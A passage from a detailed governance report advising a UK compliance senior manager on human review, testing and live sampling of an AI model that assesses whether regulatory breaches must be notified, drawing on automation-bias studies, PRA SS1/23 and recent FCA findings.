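| 3. Consultant | The model recommends "not notifiable", and a person weighs the evidence and decides | Operates effectively, but may require effective human challenge |
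| 4. Approver | The model prepares the closure or the notification, and a person authorises it | Increasing complexity: accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| 5. Observer | The model closes incidents within agreed limits, and a person monitors the results | Pressure point: meaningful human control is difficult to evidence |

An AI system that prepares a regulatory return for a senior manager to sign would also be at level 4. The return resembles a finished breach notification because in both cases the manager signs off on figures that someone else's system assembled.

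Mills thinks that, without guidance, the opacity of AI at levels 4 and 5 could make it hard for a regulator to identify who was really responsible. Changes in a model's performance over time could make this harder still. But he also thinks that future models may be less opaque, and that better assurance tools could make it easier for managers to take reasonable steps. These findings are judgements drawn from 140 written submissions and many meetings, not from tests of how firms supervise AI. The Review also covers only retail finance, so its findings may not apply to an investment bank that deals only with other institutions, though the bank can still use the scale.

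The levels describe what a person is supposed to do, and a firm can easily place itself too low on the scale. At level 4, nothing happens until a person agrees. This protects the firm only if the person would sometimes refuse, which requires being able to tell a bad draft from a good one. The lender's reviewer sees only the draft, so they cannot tell the difference and approve both. Without the reviewer, the firm would close the same incidents with the same errors, so approval without real checking is level 5 in practice.

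It may be worse than an openly declared level 5. At level 5, the firm has at least agreed limits on what the model may do, and someone monitors the outcomes. A firm that believes it has an approver may have neither limits nor monitoring, because it regards the approval as the control. Mills warns that oversight can weaken if reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the output, although he does not say that this moves a firm up a level.

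Even a hurried reviewer can catch errors visible in the text, such as a refund for customers who supposedly suffered no harm. The process is at level 4 for those errors and at level 5 for errors hidden in the underlying records. A reviewer who never changes a draft may have an excellent model, but the approvals alone cannot show this, because a careless reviewer of a poor model would produce the same record.

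This matters to an SMF16 holder because Mills finds that the regime works well at level 3, the level a policy document would probably claim, but expects control to be hard to demonstrate at level 5. The holder can give reviewers enough time and access to check each draft properly before approving it. For small incidents, the holder could instead acknowledge that nobody checks each draft, and set limits and monitoring accordingly.

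### Sorting incidents by severity and reversibility

Firms cannot examine every late letter as closely as they should examine 3,000 wrong balances. Mills expects retail firms to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls where an action is high-value or material to a customer. The same approach works for breach analysis, with two additions.

The first addition is a rule about who sorts incidents by severity. If the model decides from the incident log that an incident is minor, and the firm then gives minor incidents the lightest review, one wrong figure undermines both the analysis and the check on it. The model should therefore be allowed to move an incident into a more serious category, but only a person who has looked at the underlying records should move one down. The second addition is a category for incidents of unknown severity. The lender's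 incident belonged there on the first day, when the figure of 310 was an unverified log entry.

The table is a suggestion, not a regulatory standard. "Reversible" means the firm can put the customer back in roughly the position they would have been in without the breach. A minor incident can still be notifiable if it breaks a requirement that has no significance test, so the person has to confirm the rule in every row.

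| Severity | Reversibility | Example | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Easy | Forty correct statements go out two days late | Approver: an analyst checks the number against the mailing records and closes the incident. Observer only if testing has shown that the model recognises such incidents reliably. |
| Minor | Hard | A letter about one customer's arrears goes to a former address, where a stranger opens it | Consultant: an analyst reads the account history, speaks to the customer and decides. |
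| Unknown | Unknown | The log gives 310 wrong balances, and nobody knows who counted them | Collaborator: an analyst uses the model to search the records and opens accounts outside the list. The firm treats the incident as serious until then. |
| Serious | Mostly easy | Three thousand customers receive wrong balances, and the firm can refund those who overpaid | Consultant: the analyst tests the draft against the loan records, and the SMF16 holder or a named deputy decides on notification the same day. |
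| Serious | Hard | Wrong arrears data leads the firm to take customers to court, and some lose their homes | Operator: people run the investigation and use the model only for searches and summaries. The SMF16 holder decides in person and telephones the FCA at once. |

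## Judging whether a brief review catches the model's errors

Most of these human roles depend on someone noticing when a draft is wrong. No published experiment appears to have tested this on breach analysis, but researchers have studied people checking AI output on court files, company reports, credit decisions and medical cases. People usually caught simple errors when the evidence was in front of them, but did much worse when spotting the error took judgement. The lender's missing letter template would be even harder to notice.

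### Why reviewers accept wrong drafts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this bias in settings such as aviation, where people act on incorrect advice and overlook problems that the system did not flag. A reviewer at the lender could make both mistakes by accepting the figure of 310 and never asking about lost interest because the draft did not mention it.

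One cause is anchoring. People who see an answer first tend to adjust it slightly instead of working out their own. If the first line of a draft is "not notifiable", the reviewer starts by looking for reasons to disagree and has only three minutes to find one. Fluent writing may make this worse. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), fluent explanations make a language model's advice more credible. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the link between fluency and automation bias plausible and notes that none of the studies it identified tested that link directly.

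Attention also drops when errors are rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target object. They missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. Reading a breach analysis is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved fifty sound drafts in a row is in a similar position. A more accurate model could therefore make reviewers worse at catching its errors. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study of recruiters that found a similar effect, known as "falling asleep at the wheel". The more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they performed worse than inexperienced colleagues.

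People are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about, so workload matters too. Reviewing forty drafts at three minutes each takes two hours of continuous concentration, usually on top of other work.

Even a fully alert reviewer can catch few errors without the source documents. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a language model, rather than a person, as the reviewer. The model checked AI-written briefs on company results that contained planted errors, and could look up lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

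Reviewers also feel pressure to approve drafts in the queue, because approving one takes a single click, while rejecting it means writing a reason, phoning the operations team and leaving the incident open on someone's dashboard.

### What people caught in experiments

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct an AI less often when correcting it takes more effort. They showed 2,784 people in the US ten tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure described as coming from an AI, and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures, using types of error that language models had made on the same task. Participants who also had to enter the correct number whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer right ones, so overall accuracy barely changed.

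The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of simple misspellings, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the definitions to spot. The participants were ordinary online workers, and a compliance analyst should know the rules much better. But the participants had the source table on the same screen, which the lender's reviewer does not, and deciding whether a breach is significant is much more like applying a definition than spotting a typo.

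The FCA has published research on a related question, whether explanations help people challenge an algorithm. For *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five hypothetical credit decisions, some of them wrong, and asked whether they would accept or challenge each one. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The control explanation described the data available to the algorithm, and the fullest added the factors it had used and its exact decision rule.

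| Error in the credit decision | People who caught it, control explanation | People who caught it, fullest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data about the applicant | 92% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 59% |
| Relevant factors ignored | 51% | 31% |

People who received the fullest explanation were nevertheless slightly more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing the rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether the rule made sense. A draft that works through the FCA's four factors for significance could have a similar effect, because the reviewer may check that all four are covered and forget to ask whether the facts are complete. The participants were judging as consumers, and the researchers warn that the results may be specific to their design. Even so, a firm should not assume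 that a longer explanation leads to a better check.

The task closest to compliance review comes from a Los Angeles court. If someone is sued over a debt and does not respond, the court can give the creditor a default judgment, provided the file meets certain legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 files, with up to ten minutes per file. One group worked alone, while the other saw a language model's recommendation on each requirement, with links to the passages it relied on.

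The assisted students were right on about 94% of requirements, against 88% for unaided students, and took 26% less time. They also rejected more of the files with the most serious defects (82% against 73%), but each group had only 11 reviews of such files. They caught most of the model's mistakes but accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. These results are encouraging for AI-assisted review, but the students had the whole file, a checklist and more than three times as long as the lender's reviewer.

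Doctors did worse in a trial in Pakistan, where the errors were more frequent. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73%, against 85% for the group with unaltered advice, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice was worse than none. It suggests that a training course will not be enough to protect a compliance team from a model's errors.

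Seniority only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies that reported automation bias used online workers or tasks that did not match the participants' jobs. Studies in which experts did their usual work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. A compliance analyst may therefore be harder to mislead than the other studies suggest, but only if the analyst has the time and records to do the job properly.

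### Which remedies have helped

A firm can ask reviewers to form a view before they see the model's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold 67 times. Switching was right in 29 cases, but in the other 38, about 7% of assessments, bad advice overturned a correct judgement. The study did not compare these specialists with people who saw the advice immediately.

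*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively can reduce over-reliance, but people then also ignore correct advice more often. For a breach analysis, the reviewer could write two lines on the incident before opening the AI's draft. This is probably worth the time for an incident of unknown severity, though not for forty letters sent late. It also won't help if the reviewer bases those lines on the same faulty log the AI used.

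Showing the source passages looks more promising. In the court study, the assistant reduced errors by 62% on whether the evidence supported the balance owed, and by almost half on the date of the last payment and the debtor's address. All three questions required searching a long file for a specific fact. Every student with the assistant also had the citations, so the study cannot separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations.

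*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) reports a trial in which 14 analysts from two provincial securities regulators looked for companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Those who received AI reports with the evidence for each claim had a detection rate 28 percentage points higher than the others and finished 43% faster. The sample was very small, but the analysts were doing something close to their real work. However, a citation can only lead the reviewer to a record the model received, so it would not reveal the second letter template.

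A second reader can be a person or another model. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. He did not count false alarms, which would probably also increase with more systems. If the lender gave a second model the same incident log, it would probably repeat the 310, so giving the second reader different records would help more than using a different model.

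Doctors have also done better with a second opinion from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases, again with errors in three of the AI recommendations. Some also saw a figure for the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. It received both aids together, so the trial does not show which one worked.

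Airports test security screeners by sometimes showing them fake images of weapons. A compliance team could similarly put drafts with known mistakes into the review queue, as long as somebody removes them before the firm acts on them. Encountering errors may not by itself make people more careful. In the emissions experiment, participants whose first three figures were all wrong checked the next seven no better than those whose first three were all right. Telling people what they had missed seems more likely to help, but the researchers did not test this. Even if reviewers learn nothing from planted errors, the SMF16 holder can use them to measure directly what the review catches.

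No published trial appears to have limited the number of cases per hour and counted the errors, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Under time pressure, the tissue specialists did not accept bad advice more often, but they made larger errors when they accepted it. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer caught more errors once the researchers allowed for other differences, but they also rejected more correct figures. A firm can still work out a limit from how long the task takes. If reading the rule and opening five accounts takes fifteen minutes, a reviewer can properly check at most four drafts an hour.

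A bonus made no difference in the emissions experiment, although it was only 75p for the top 10% of participants. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. A firm would therefore be unwise to make the tool's keenest supporter its only reviewer. But reviewers can also be too sceptical. Gies Business (2026) describes research on auditors who defensively discounted good AI-based advice when they felt their own AI skills were inadequate.

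### Whether people alone would do better

These experiments can make human review look worse than it is, because they focus on cases where the AI was wrong. A fair assessment also has to count the breaches that analysts miss without AI.

Hurried human reviewers can miss many errors, as the Los Angeles court shows. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each file and have to verify over a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for default judgment and found major defects in six, but the court had granted all 92. If the attorneys caught such defects half the time, the chance of missing all six would have been under 2%. The unaided students, with ten minutes and a checklist, rejected 73% of the files with major defects, so more time and a better procedure may help a great deal even without AI.

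People also make many of the same mistakes as the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 57% of the consultations where its suggestion was wrong. Physicians who never saw the suggestions gave the same wrong diagnosis in 40% of such cases, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some of what looks like automation bias may just be due to the difficulty of the cases.

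Adding a person to a strong model does not always improve the results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks and in cases where the AI was stronger than the person. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources.

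The court study is more favourable to people and AI working together. Students using the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Auditing offers some weaker evidence. A post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, *AI* (2026), reports that the deficiency rate in US inspections of EY audits fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI. The firm has an interest in that explanation, and it changed several things at once.

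A good model with light review may therefore miss fewer breaches than a tired analyst, at least where the records are complete and the rule is clear. The argument is weaker when the log is wrong, as it was at the lender. Light review may also leave a model's repeated mistakes in place. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's errors were more systematic when they corrected machine suggestions than when they worked alone.

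A firm could settle the question for its own incidents with a controlled comparison. An independent panel with full access to the records would first decide which of several hundred closed incidents were notifiable. The firm would then assign the incidents at random to four groups:

- an analyst working without the model
- the model with no reviewer
- the model with a three-minute review
- the model with a reviewer who opens the underlying records

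For each group, the firm would count missed breaches, unnecessary notifications and hours of work. If the three-minute review missed as many breaches as the model alone, it would add nothing. The sample should include incidents with incomplete logs, because an analyst is most likely to outperform the model on those. No financial firm appears to have published a comparison like this.

### Specifying what the reviewer does

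*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on Risk.net, reports that executives from the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board consider human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI, and want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants raised a similar concern with the Bank in February 2026.

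Mills agrees that it is not enough to say that a person remains "in the loop", but he still considers human oversight critical. He lists five things firms need to be clear about, and the table applies them to the lender.

| What the firm must specify | A possible answer for the lender |
|---|---|
| What the person is expected to do | Read the rule the draft cites, find out who counted the 310, and open five accounts outside the list |
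| What information they receive | The draft, the incident log, the loan records and recent complaints |
| When they can intervene | At any time before the incident closes, with authority to keep it open |
| How challenge is recorded | A note of each question, the answer and any change to the conclusion |
| How escalation works | A named deputy of the SMF16 holder answers doubtful cases the same day |

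Many policies require only that a competent person "reviews" the draft, which would cover none of this. The first row is the most useful because it defines the review as specific actions that the reviewer either did or did not do.

### Signs that a review has become nominal

A review is nominal when the reviewer's approval no longer depends on what the draft says. Neither the FCA nor the PRA appears to have published a list of warning signs, but the experiments and the lender's example suggest several. A firm can find most of these signs in its system logs.

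| Sign | Why it is a concern | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves almost every draft | The Los Angeles court granted all 92 requests, including the six with major defects | The model is very good, which planted errors would help to show |
| Reading times are too short | Reading 1,500 words in three minutes means 500 words a minute, about twice the usual speed | Much of the draft is standard text that the reviewer knows |
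| Simple and serious incidents take equally long | The reviewer may be working to a target time | The firm sends only similar incidents to this queue |
| The reviewer never opens a source record | Nobody could notice a wrong figure in the log | The draft displays the relevant records in full |
| Edits change only spelling and tone | The reviewer is proofreading | The facts and reasoning were sound |
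| Approvals come in bursts before a deadline | The reviewer may be clearing the queue | The reviewer read the drafts earlier and approved them together |
| Nobody escalates a case | Reviewers may not know how, or may expect a bad reception | The queue contains only minor incidents |

No single sign is conclusive, and reading time is particularly easy to misinterpret. Participants in the emissions experiment spent about 55 seconds on each table whether or not they got the answer right. If a firm imposes a minimum reading time, reviewers may leave the draft open while they answer emails.

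An SMF16 holder who suspects that reviews are too cursory can check in a few minutes by picking an incident from last week and asking the reviewer why it was not notifiable and what they checked. A reviewer who can only repeat the model's draft has probably not reviewed it. If the monthly summary already shows 99% approval and an average reading time of seventy seconds, the holder needs to treat those figures as a warning and act on them.

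## Testing the model and sampling its output, with a worked example

A 99% approval rate is more worrying the more often the model is wrong. The SMF16 holder can check the model's error rate by testing it before launch on incidents where the firm already knows the right answer, and by re-examining some of its live decisions afterwards. Unlike a vendor's letter, these checks show how the model performs on the firm's own incidents and untidy logs.

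### Building a test set

A test set is a collection of past incidents, each with an agreed answer. The lender might take incidents from the last four years and have two experienced people with full access to the records decide separately whether each one was notifiable, with a third person settling disagreements. The reviewers should judge each incident afresh rather than copy the original decision, because some of those decisions may have missed a breach, and a model that repeated the mistake would be marked correct. They also have to apply today's rules, since the FCA's guidance on what to report changed in June 2026.

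Agreeing on the right answers is hard even when the questions are elementary. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on sets of elementary questions, and its audit threw out 115 of 251 sets for faults such as ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or a variant that changed the task. It is much less clear-cut whether 310 wrong balances are significant. If the lender's two experts disagree about one incident in ten, it makes little sense to demand 99% accuracy from the model.

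For each incident, the model should receive only what it would have had on the day, with the operations team's abbreviations left in and the letter template still missing. A tidied case file makes the test too easy. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with firms, warns that firms frequently test models on clean data and then use them in messier conditions, which makes the test results too optimistic.

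The set also needs enough notifiable incidents. If one incident in twenty is notifiable, a random selection of 200 will contain only about ten, so the firm should include every notifiable incident it can find. A small firm may have to alter old incidents or invent new ones, though invented incidents tend to be neater than real ones. The firm should hide part of the set from whoever writes the model's instructions until the final test. Otherwise, they may adjust the instructions until the model passes, without making it better at assessing new incidents.

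### Counting missed breaches separately from false alarms

The miss rate is the share of notifiable incidents that the model labels "not notifiable". The false-alarm rate is the share of non-notifiable incidents that it flags as notifiable. A single accuracy figure combines the two and can be higher for the worse tool.

Suppose the lender tests two versions of the model's instructions on 100 notifiable breaches and 300 other incidents. Version A misses 6 breaches and raises 30 false alarms, so it is right on 91% of incidents. Version B raises only 4 false alarms and is right on 94%, but it misses 20 breaches, more than three times as many. Version A is almost certainly the better choice, because a missed breach does far more harm than a false alarm.

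The firm should record how serious each miss was and count a blank or refused answer as a failure. Kelly and colleagues counted blanks and refusals this way in their test, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts at harmless questions. An incident log that describes fraud or hacking might trigger refusals more often.

### Repeating each case and changing its wording

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer per incident is weak evidence. Kelly and colleagues measured this on 18 models, using 136 sets of four closely related questions. People can answer most of these questions in about a minute, such as counting objects in a picture or following a formatting instruction. The researchers ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would get a whole set right, with four attempts at each of the four questions.

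The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on all 16 attempts, their average fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 93.4% on a single try to 73.7%.

Some of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 attempts in a row right only 72% of the time. The questions were also unusually hard for AI, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had failed. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and on text-only sets the nine highest-ranked models scored between 83% and 97%. These figures therefore can't predict how often a model will misjudge a breach. People got about 91% of the original questions right.

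The pattern of errors is more useful to a compliance team than the scores. Among the top 12 models, sets with any failure usually had only one failed question out of four. A firm that tests one wording of each incident could easily miss the wording its model gets wrong. In some wrong answers, the model solved a familiar puzzle and missed a changed detail. A breach model might do the same with an incident that looks like a routine late letter but also involves lost interest.

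The lender could write four versions of each test incident, changing the names, the order of the facts and the operations team's description of the fault, and run each version four times. An incident would pass only if all 16 answers were right. Testing 400 incidents would take 6,400 runs, which software can do unattended. In live use, the firm could run each draft several times and send any incident with conflicting answers to a person.

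Consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that has only the faulty log may report 310 wrong balances in all 16 samples.

The Los Angeles court study is more direct evidence on legal work. In that study, the assistant alone came close to the 94% accuracy of the students who used it. But the assistant had the whole file, whereas a breach analysis may depend on facts missing from the log. A model that scores well on court files is therefore worth testing on breaches, but it still needs that test.

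### Setting a threshold for launch

The firm should write down the threshold before it runs the test, because people who have spent six months on a project tend to find reasons to accept a disappointing result. The lender might require that the model:

- misses no more than 5 of the 100 notifiable incidents
- misses none of the most serious ones
- misses no more than analysts do when they work from the same logs

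Without the comparison with analysts, nobody can tell whether 5% is good or bad. If an SMF16 holder rejects a model with a 6% miss rate and keeps a manual process that misses 12%, the firm will miss twice as many breaches as it would with the model.

Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty about a model's error rate. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent cases, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this formula to tests of how well people work with AI. Five error-free runs show only that the rate is below about 45%, and it takes 29 to show that it is below 10%. A lender with 20 notifiable incidents in its test set could therefore see a perfect score from a model that misses up to 14% of breaches. Even with 100 notifiable incidents, six misses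 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 2% to 13%.

A firm that cannot collect enough notifiable incidents can still use the model for timelines and summaries, and let a person who has read the records decide whether to notify.

### What the PRA expects of banks

The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), a supervisory statement on model risk that took effect in May 2024, already sets a standard for this kind of testing at some banks. It covers UK banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, but only if they have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It does not cover insurers, credit unions, UK branches of foreign firms or firms regulated only by the FCA. It therefore applies to the lender only if the lender is a bank with that permission. The PRA invites banks without permission to consider the principles too.

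The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical or similar techniques to turn input data into output. Both the data and the output can be qualitative. A language model that turns an incident log into "not notifiable" appears to fit this definition, and the PRA applies the principles regardless of technology. But Addleshaw Goddard points out that SS1/23 predates the widespread use of generative AI and does not explicitly address all its risks. For example, a bank has to work out for itself how to score a draft that reaches the right answer for the wrong reason.

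| What SS1/23 expects | Applied to a breach-analysis model |
|---|---|
| An inventory that compares each model's intended use with its actual use | The entry covers late letters, and somebody checks that staff are not using the model for mis-selling |
| A board-approved tolerance for errors | The board sees the miss rate, not only overall accuracy |
| Validation by people with no stake in the model's approval | Neither the vendor nor the team that wrote the instructions marks the test |
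| Validation of the firm's own use of a vendor's model, and monitoring with the firm's own outcomes | The vendor's test results do not replace the firm's test set |
| Fresh testing after a material change, comparing old and new output with what actually happened | The firm reruns the whole test set on both versions |
| Continuing checks against thresholds for acceptable performance | A monthly sample of closed incidents, with a figure that triggers action |

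How often a bank tests a model depends on the model's risk tier, which reflects its importance and complexity. A breach-analysis tool should rank high on complexity, because the PRA treats models as riskier when their output is hard to explain, predict or reproduce, and when they use unstructured data. But banks assess importance partly by a model's effect on solvency and financial performance, and breach analysis may have little effect on either. A risk team could therefore easily place the tool in a low tier and test it rarely.

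The SMF16 holder has a good argument against this, because SS1/23 lists breaking laws or regulations among the harms that model risk can cause. The PRA also found that firms had classed AI models as low complexity in their inventories when their own policies required at least medium.

Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* describes an April 2026 amendment that applies SS1/23 to these banks' stress-testing models. The amendment has little bearing on breach analysis.

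### Sampling live output and testing again after changes

A launch test can't cover incidents that happen later, so each month software should pick closed incidents at random, and someone other than the original reviewer should reopen them. That person should work from the underlying records and reach an answer before seeing the model's draft. The firm can add cases from new products or unusual incident types, but it should count them separately because they would distort the estimate for ordinary cases.

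As well as sampling at random, compliance should check how the model assessed any old breach revealed by a complaint, an audit or a supervisor's question. If the model closed the incident, the firm has found a miss.

According to the PRA's slides, checking every six months may not be enough for an AI model that adjusts itself as it runs. A language model bought from a vendor may not adjust itself, but the vendor can replace it overnight. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Fable's score on the 16-attempt measure rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. Although this was an improvement, a change this large could make a test done at launch nearly useless as a guide to the new version.

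A vendor can also change how much reasoning a model does before it answers, perhaps to save money, without changing the model's name. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% at its high setting and 63.1% at its low one. The contract should therefore require notice of changes to settings as well as versions. The firm can also run the same 30 incidents through the system every week and investigate if the answers change.

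After any material change, the lender should rerun the whole test set and read the incidents on which the answer changed. The old and new versions may each miss six breaches, but different ones, and reviewers who have learned to look for the old mistakes may not notice the new ones. The firm's own changes count too, including new instructions, a new copy of the FCA's rules or a newly connected set of records. Several small changes can add up to a large one, so the PRA suggests tracking them together.

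The PRA also suggests measurable triggers for retesting a model, fallback models that the firm has approved in advance and, in extreme cases, a kill switch. For breach analysis, the obvious fallback is an analyst, but this works only if the firm still employs enough people who can write an assessment without the model. A second AI model is a less certain fallback because different models often fail on the same question. In one of Kelly and colleagues' sets, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

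### An illustrative year with 2,000 incidents

Every number in this example is assumed. A firm has 2,000 incidents a year, 100 of them notifiable, and its model wrongly labels six of those 100 "not notifiable". A brief review takes four minutes and catches 20% of these errors. A full review, in which someone opens the underlying records, takes 45 minutes and catches 70%.

The firm could also use a tiered plan. It would give a full review to 400 high-risk incidents, which contain four of the six misses, and to a random 10% of the other 1,600. The rest would get a brief review.

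| Plan | Hours a year | Missed breaches that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 6.0 |
| Brief review of all incidents | 133 | 4.8 |
| Tiered plan | 516 | 2.7 |
| Full review of all incidents | 1,500 | 1.8 |

The fractions are averages over many similar years. The tiered plan's figures come from three groups:

| Group | Incidents | Hours | Model's misses | Misses that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
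| High risk, full review | 400 | 300 | 4.0 | 1.20 |
| Random sample, full review | 160 | 120 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Remainder, brief review | 1,440 | 96 | 1.8 | 1.44 |
| Total | 2,000 | 516 | 6.0 | 2.70 |

Neither regulator appears to have set an acceptable number of missed breaches. Six misses alone do not prove that the SMF16 holder acted unreasonably. A test that reveals a 6% miss rate helps the holder show that they checked for missed breaches. It also means they knew about the weakness, so a regulator will want to see what they did next.

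The brief review gives the firm 2,000 recorded approvals and catches about one breach a year. The approvals prove that staff followed the procedure, but not that the procedure controlled the risk. A holder who knew that the review caught only a fifth of the misses would have difficulty presenting the review as the main safeguard.

An investigator could point to the full review and say that the firm might have caught three more breaches. This shows that a better check existed, which is relevant because the FCA considers the alternatives open to a manager at the time, but it doesn't prove that a reasonable manager would have chosen it. Moving from the brief review to the tiered plan takes 383 extra hours and catches 2.1 more breaches, or about 180 hours for each one. Moving from the tiered plan to the full review takes another 984 hours and catches 0.9 more, or almost 1,100 hours each. A holder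 who made this comparison before choosing the tiered plan would have a decent answer, at least if none of the remaining missed breaches was likely to cause serious harm.

The tiered plan's estimate of 2.7 remaining breaches depends heavily on how well the firm picks its 400 high-risk incidents. If it picked them no better than chance, they would contain only 1.2 of the misses, and about four breaches would remain. The holder therefore needs evidence that the sorting works, such as the share of known past misses that it would have put in the high-risk group. The holder also needs evidence for the 20% and 70% catch rates, which the firm can get by planting errors in drafts.

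### What a clean sample can prove

On these assumptions, the full review of the 160 randomly chosen incidents would find a miss in only about one year in seven. The sample is mainly a way to estimate how many breaches the model misses in the low-risk group, and even a larger sample gives only a rough estimate.

Suppose internal audit reopens a random 300 of the roughly 1,900 incidents that the firm closed as not notifiable, and finds no errors. By the formula for clean runs, the true error rate could still be almost 1% at 95% confidence, or about 19 missed breaches in 1,900 closures. Correcting for the sizeable share of closures checked lowers this to about 17, still far more than the six that the model misses in this example.

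The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every missed breach they reopen. If they recognise only 70%, as in the full review, the limit rises from 19 to about 27.

A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that the SMF16 holder was monitoring the model and that the model was not missing breaches on a very large scale. It does not prove that the model misses few breaches. If the model had missed exactly six, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that a random sample of 300 contained none of them. To rule out six or more misses at 95% confidence, the auditors would have to reopen about 750 closures and find no missed breaches.

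A firm can learn about misses with less work from a test set, because it can fill the set with notifiable incidents. It learns more about the miss rate from 100 of those than from 300 random closures, very few of which were notifiable. But a firm can't use a test set to discover a new kind of fault in the business, so it also needs to sample closures.

If the auditors find a missed breach, the firm has to notify the FCA immediately. One error in a sample of 300 suggests about six in 1,900 closures, though there could plausibly be as many as 30. The SMF16 holder should reopen every closure that involves the same product, letter template or rule as the missed breach, without waiting for next month's sample.

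## Keeping the records an investigator would ask for

A monthly sample helps an SMF16 holder in an investigation only if someone can show, perhaps years later, what the results were and what the holder did next. The FCA's latest publications on AI indicate which weaknesses its staff are finding, and so which records a firm is likely to need.

### What the FCA published in October and November 2026

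The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI on 19 October 2026 and updated the page on 1 December. It drew the examples from supervision, from talks with the industry and from its AI Lab, which Regulation Tomorrow (2025) dates to October 2024. Firms apply to join the lab's testing schemes, so some of the good examples may come from firms that were already confident in their controls.

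The governance findings matter most to an SMF16 holder. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) includes a media alert that summarises the FCA's criticisms as weak oversight, unclear accountability and monitoring gaps. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports a further concern about firms' dependence on their suppliers. The table applies these weaknesses to the lender. Its illustrations and suggested records are not the FCA's.

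| Weakness | How it might look at the lender | Record that would answer it |
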